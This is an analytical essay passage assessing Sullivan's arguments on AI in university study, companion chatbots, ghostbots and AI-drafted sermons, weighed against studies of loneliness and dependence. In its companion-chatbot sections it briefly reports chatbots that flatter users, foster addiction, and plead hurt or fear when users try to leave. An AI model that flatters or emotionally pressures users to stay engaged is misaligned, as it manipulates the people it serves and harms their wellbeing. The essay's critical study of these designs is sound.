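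*StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on practice versions of the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. For someone who only wants to get into graduate school, that may be enough to decide which tutor to choose. Sullivan, however, writes in *Comment* that students acquire virtues such as humility and intellectual courage partly by imitating teachers who live alongside them. The practice tests did not measure whether students with human tutors gained such virtues, and a few hours of test preparation might be too little for either tutor to affect anyone's character.

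The lack of evidence is a problem for Sullivan as well. Many students struggled through difficult books before 2022 without becoming noticeably more virtuous. A better test would follow students for years after they had taken similar courses with and without AI. Researchers could give them a difficult new text and access to a chatbot, then see who still chose to read the text. Even that would measure study habits more directly than kindness or honesty. Students who were allowed AI in Contractor and Reyes's experiment reported enjoying the work 11% more, a result that would probably have interested Weil, given how much she valued joy in study.

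### A ban or AI fluency

*AI-proof the Core Curriculum* (2025), an editorial in Notre Dame's student newspaper, The Observer, called for a no-tolerance policy in introductory humanities courses, with in-class essays and oral exams that would make cheating with AI nearly impossible. It accepted that AI could be useful in science and maths. Sullivan mentioned the editorial in her first column on DELTA but neither endorsed nor rejected the ban. In Comment, she writes that generative AI is not going away, "nor should it", and that whether students use it matters less than whether they are becoming people who can tell what is true and love others well.

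Sullivan is more restrictive about young children. When her niece asked for a robot for her birthday, Sullivan's first thought was to keep her away from AI for as long as she could. She told Notre Dame Stories that little children need what her friend Andy Crouch calls "magic free spaces", where things can move slowly and they can learn to relate to others. She bought the robot once she learned it was a plastic toy with no AI. She did not propose keeping children away from AI as a rule for other parents.

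In her column, Sullivan relies on individual college students to choose well. The editorial board thought it naive to expect students always to restrain themselves, and unfair to let those who cheat gain an advantage over those who don't. In the Turkish experiment, students who practised with the ordinary chatbot did worse on the exam but did not think they had learned less. This is another reason for concern, because people who do not notice how AI harms them can hardly take that harm into account when deciding whether to use it.

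This is a good reason for professors to set rules and to hold some assessments without AI. It is a weaker reason to ban AI from every part of a course, since Li and colleagues found that tools designed by instructors can help. However, their trial covered applied science and maths, and the editorial board wanted to ban AI in the humanities. None of these experiments tested how students are affected by a semester of reading AI summaries instead of Plato.

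Notre Dame lets professors allow AI for all assignments, some or none (*Students, Faculty Cautiously Embrace AI as a Supplementary Learning Tool*, Notre Dame Magazine). According to *Fall Staff Town Hall highlights ‘human-centered AI,’ community partnerships* (NDWorks, 2026), the university's president, Father Robert Dowd, said at the town hall in October 2026 that students should be "AI fluent" and also proficient in "those qualities that are uniquely human". The provost, John McGreevy, said at the same event that he wanted to preserve "some friction", including hard maths problems and long, difficult texts.

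Sullivan doubts that universities need to teach students how to use AI. She writes in Comment that companies design these products to be easy to use, and that nobody needed a class to learn Google. But in the same essay she says society introduced internet search with "shocking negligence" and left her generation to deal with misinformation on its own. Her own example suggests that people can find a tool easy to use and still need help using it well.

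A course could provide that help without teaching students to write prompts. A university task force has been considering whether to require every undergraduate to study data, AI or computing. The Observer's *University task force examines adding AI core requirement* (2025) lists "History of AI" and "AI and the Labor Market" among the possible classes. Students could take either one and still write their philosophy essays by hand in class.

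## Judging companion chatbots and automated care

Sullivan's objection to automating friendship and care begins with the fact that they involve a second person, whereas a student who gets a chatbot to write her essay mostly harms herself. In her November 2025 column, *Cultivating the virtue of love in light of AI*, she responds to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and other executives who have proposed companion chatbots as a solution to loneliness.

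### No one on the other side

With these chatbots, she writes, "there is no human on the other side of the glowing screen." She doesn't explain in the column why that matters, but according to DELTA's newsletter, relationships of all kinds get their meaning from "two-way exchanges". Friends both give and receive, and if nobody is there to do either, a chatbot can only simulate companionship.

"No human" is stronger than the argument needs. A dog isn't human, but few owners would say their dog only simulates companionship. The argument depends on whether anyone is there who can care back. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius, in the University of Chicago Center for Practical Wisdom's *Wisdom in the News*, defines an ideal friendship as one between people who care about each other for their own sake. She says companion chatbots cannot do this, at least at their current stage. To say they never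 will, Sullivan has to rely on her view that software processes information without grasping anything.

If friendship requires care and chatbots can't care, then chatbots aren't friends, however content their users are. But people can still enjoy chatbots, just as they enjoy novels whose characters don't care about them. Someone who knows that his companion is software isn't deceived, and the fact that it isn't a friend gives him no reason to stop using it unless it keeps him from having real friends.

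Sullivan also predicts how these products affect people, and experiments could prove her wrong. She says they are sometimes sycophantic, flattering their users, and sometimes very addictive. She argues that relationships with humans are messy and can hurt, but that the work they require teaches people to know themselves. Her claim that "we can't satisfy our loneliness through digital means" can be tested if she means the feeling of being lonely, but not if she means the need for friends.

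### Ghostbots

Sullivan makes her prediction most explicitly about ghostbots, which companies build from a dead person's texts, emails, photos and videos. She worries that mourners will come to depend on "shallow copies" of the people they loved and that this will stunt their ability to connect with the living, though she grants that ghostbots may seem like a wonderful way to process grief.

A ghostbot imitates someone who has died. A widow who uses one gets no reply from her husband himself, but she gets none from rereading his letters either, and hardly anyone would object to that. The letters, however, contain only what he wrote. If she asks the ghostbot whether to sell the house, it will answer in his voice with advice he never gave. That is a reason for caution even if she never becomes dependent on the ghostbot.

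Death also normally ends the exchange. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists the absence of a natural endpoint among the traits that could make companions harmful. One of its examples is Eternime, a defunct startup that tried to create replicas of dead relatives that would "live forever". Research is needed to determine whether ghostbots prolong or ease grief. Trials of ordinary companions can't show this, because those chatbots don't imitate someone the user has lost.

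### Raising children and preaching

Sullivan lists raising a child among the things people "absolutely should not pass off to AI", and calls it "deeply inefficient" work. Her argument against AI summaries of Aristotle was about what the student loses by using them, but when a parent hands over child-rearing, the child loses too. Software could read a bedtime story without a tired father's impatience, but the child would miss half an hour of his attention.

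Parents have long had help, from babysitters to television, so this can't rule out every automated task. Knox and colleagues mention stuffed animals from the company Curio that use a language model to talk to children as young as three. A toy like that might harmlessly occupy a child while dinner cooks. It would be more worrying if the child began confiding in the toy instead of her parents.

Sullivan also objects to using AI to write sermons. Bhutani (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that roughly a quarter of American pastors use AI to help write theirs, up from 12% in 2024, according to the research firm Barna Group. Sullivan told the paper that using AI to draft anything spoken in worship misunderstands what Christians believe is happening in a homily. She said of handing scripture to software, "Martin Luther is rolling over in his grave." She sees churches as one of the few places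 left where people quietly meet someone else with nothing between them.

Luther is an awkward example, because he published model sermons for other pastors to use. Sullivan could answer that a believer wrote them, so the congregation still heard someone's faith. Pope Leo made much the same point to clergy earlier in the year, when he said that a true homily shares faith and that AI cannot do this.

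Darrell Stetler, a pastor in Oklahoma City, offers a better counterargument. He used to spend 10 to 15 hours preparing a sermon, and AI saves him several of them. He says he spends that time on people, and on the day Bhutani describes he had been at a church member's hospital bedside. If human presence matters as much as Sullivan thinks, the visit may be worth more than the hours he would have spent on research and phrasing. Her remark was about drafting the words of worship, and it doesn't clearly cover brainstorming, which half of pastors use AI for.

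She has a related complaint about "Godbots", chatbots trained on religious texts that answer moral questions as if they were God. In *Embodiment*, another column from November 2025, she questions their training data and authority, but she considers it worse that people who consult them miss the chance to meet a fellow human being. They do lose that chance if they would otherwise have talked to a minister, but some of them might have talked to nobody. Justin Lester, a pastor in California, built a chatbot called PastorGPT that more than 30 churches now use. He saw in its anonymised data that teenagers were increasingly talking about bullying, which some of them might never have raised with him in person. He prepared a lesson on it in response.

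### Whether companions relieve loneliness

Companion chatbots seem to make people feel less lonely for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues report that talking to an AI companion in an experiment reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a week-long study, the companion reduced loneliness consistently. This is evidence against Sullivan if she means that software cannot relieve the feeling. But the human partner in the experiment was a stranger, and a week is too short to show whether users neglect their friends.

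Longer trials have been less encouraging. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. The review also covers a study in which texting with a random human peer reduced loneliness more than a highly supportive chatbot did.

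In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text or in one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Across all groups, those who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot.

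*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, which was in turn associated with lower well-being. This fits Sullivan's prediction, but the links were weak. People whose use was one standard deviation more intensive had well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower in association with spending less time with others. The researchers also measured chatbot use and time with others in the same survey, so people may have turned to chatbots after losing touch with friends.

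The best causal evidence that AI displaces human contact comes from people who mostly weren't looking for companionship. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. About 84% said productivity was their most frequent use. Those who abstained for two weeks saw more people in person, and their loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

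The effects were small and reported by people who knew which group they were in, and abstaining did not improve their mood or general well-being. But the participants' explanations support what Sullivan says about Godbots. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to AI, so even a chatbot that doesn't pose as a friend can take away a reason to talk to friends.

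The evidence that companions are addictive is mixed. In the 21-day trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion, and 108 of the 439 people in Zhang and colleagues' second survey had stopped using Character.AI. Sullivan's most serious prediction, that people will lose some of their *ability* to form real bonds, is still largely untested. People can see friends less often without becoming worse at friendship. A study could test the prediction by having people use a companion for a year and then observing how they handle a disagreement with a new roommate.

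### Traits that companies could remove

Some of the harm that Sullivan fears depends on design. Knox and colleagues analyse four traits of companion chatbots in detail and hypothesise that they have causes that designers, companies or policymakers could change. High attachment anxiety is probably the easiest trait to remove. Some chatbots have said they felt hurt or afraid when users wanted to leave, and a company could train them not to say this.

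It would be harder to stop users feeling protective. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who knew that his companion was a program and still worried about what would happen to it without him. A companion that never claimed to suffer might provoke less of this worry, but it would also be less believable, and believability is part of what companies sell. Companies could also design companions so that the relationship ends. Some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and left their owners without dying. Adults might object strongly if their companions did the same. The remaining trait, vulnerability to the company shutting the product down, depends more on the business than on the software. A company could promise long notice of a shutdown but couldn't guarantee that it would stay solvent.

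There is reason to doubt that companies will make these changes voluntarily. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, describe an "engagement–wellbeing paradox", in which people use companions to escape loneliness while developers can profit by keeping them dependent. A company whose companion helped a user make friends might lose a customer. The argument doesn't show that every developer gives in to this incentive.

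Sullivan's argument about relationships would apply even to a perfectly designed companion chatbot. Better design could remove the flattery and the pleas to stay, but the user would still not be talking to a person.

### People with no one else

Sullivan compares chatbots with human friends, and many people would do well to choose the friends, but some don't have that choice. A housebound woman whose relatives have died may have only a chatbot to talk to at three in the morning. According to an essay published by the American Psychoanalytic Association (APsA), AI companionship can offer "genuine stability and relief" to people who struggle with disability, social anxiety or isolation, but people who get used to relationships that make no room for another person's needs may start to find human ones demanding. That risk is a weak reason to deny comfort to someone who has no human relationships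 to damage.

Sullivan's argument gives everyone else a reason to think the woman still needs company. A care home that gave its residents chatbots and then cut back on visits could not claim to have replaced the visitors. Muldoon and Parke argue that companion products fill a gap left by declining public investment in mental health services and community life, and Sullivan's argument explains why filling it with software leaves the original need unmet. The study of random peers also suggests that even someone who isn't a close friend may be able to help. A charity that paired isolated people with strangers to text might do more for their loneliness than a chatbot.

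Her argument doesn't address what the woman should do until such help arrives. Sullivan ends the column by reminding readers that God loves each of them, which may comfort a believer but offers an atheist no guidance. Michael Baggot takes a more practical Catholic position in the Institute for Human Ecology's *AI Companions*. He accepts that a chatbot can seem "better than nothing" to people without support and might help them out of despair, but says the relief should be temporary and lead them back to other people. This suits someone new to a city better than someone who will probably be isolated for the rest of her life, and I see nothing in the two-way argument that would justify taking the chatbot away from her.

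Patients with dementia may not understand that they are talking to a machine, so the defence that users know what they are getting fails for them. *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a study in which 69% of older adults were uncomfortable with the idea of being allowed to believe that an artificial companion was human. A nurse might still decide that a calm evening matters more than the patient's false belief, but she would have to admit that she was permitting a deception.

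### What Sullivan asks of users and companies

In her column on love, Sullivan tells readers that no digital companion can offer them God's love and that "we shouldn't settle for anything less." Here she discourages people from relying on companions, but she does not tell them never to use one or ask companies to stop building them. She later came to doubt even her wish for chatbots without personalities.

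Notre Dame's statement of DELTA asks for more than the column does. It says people must judge technologies, including chatbots, by whether they "foster compassion—or distort it", and policies must guide the use of AI in healthcare and other areas "where embodied life matters most". The statement doesn't amount to a ban either. A hospital could follow it by letting software remind patients to take their medicine while keeping nurses' visits.

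Other critics want the law to take some products off the market. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) calls companion bots a public health problem, especially for children, and argues that legislators should treat the strictest measures as recalls, like those for faulty cars and drugs. Companies could then compete while meeting the same minimum safety standard. Sullivan's prediction about addiction would support such a law if better evidence confirmed it. Governments don't usually recall products for being poor substitutes for love, so her point that a chatbot is nobody's friend would not be enough.
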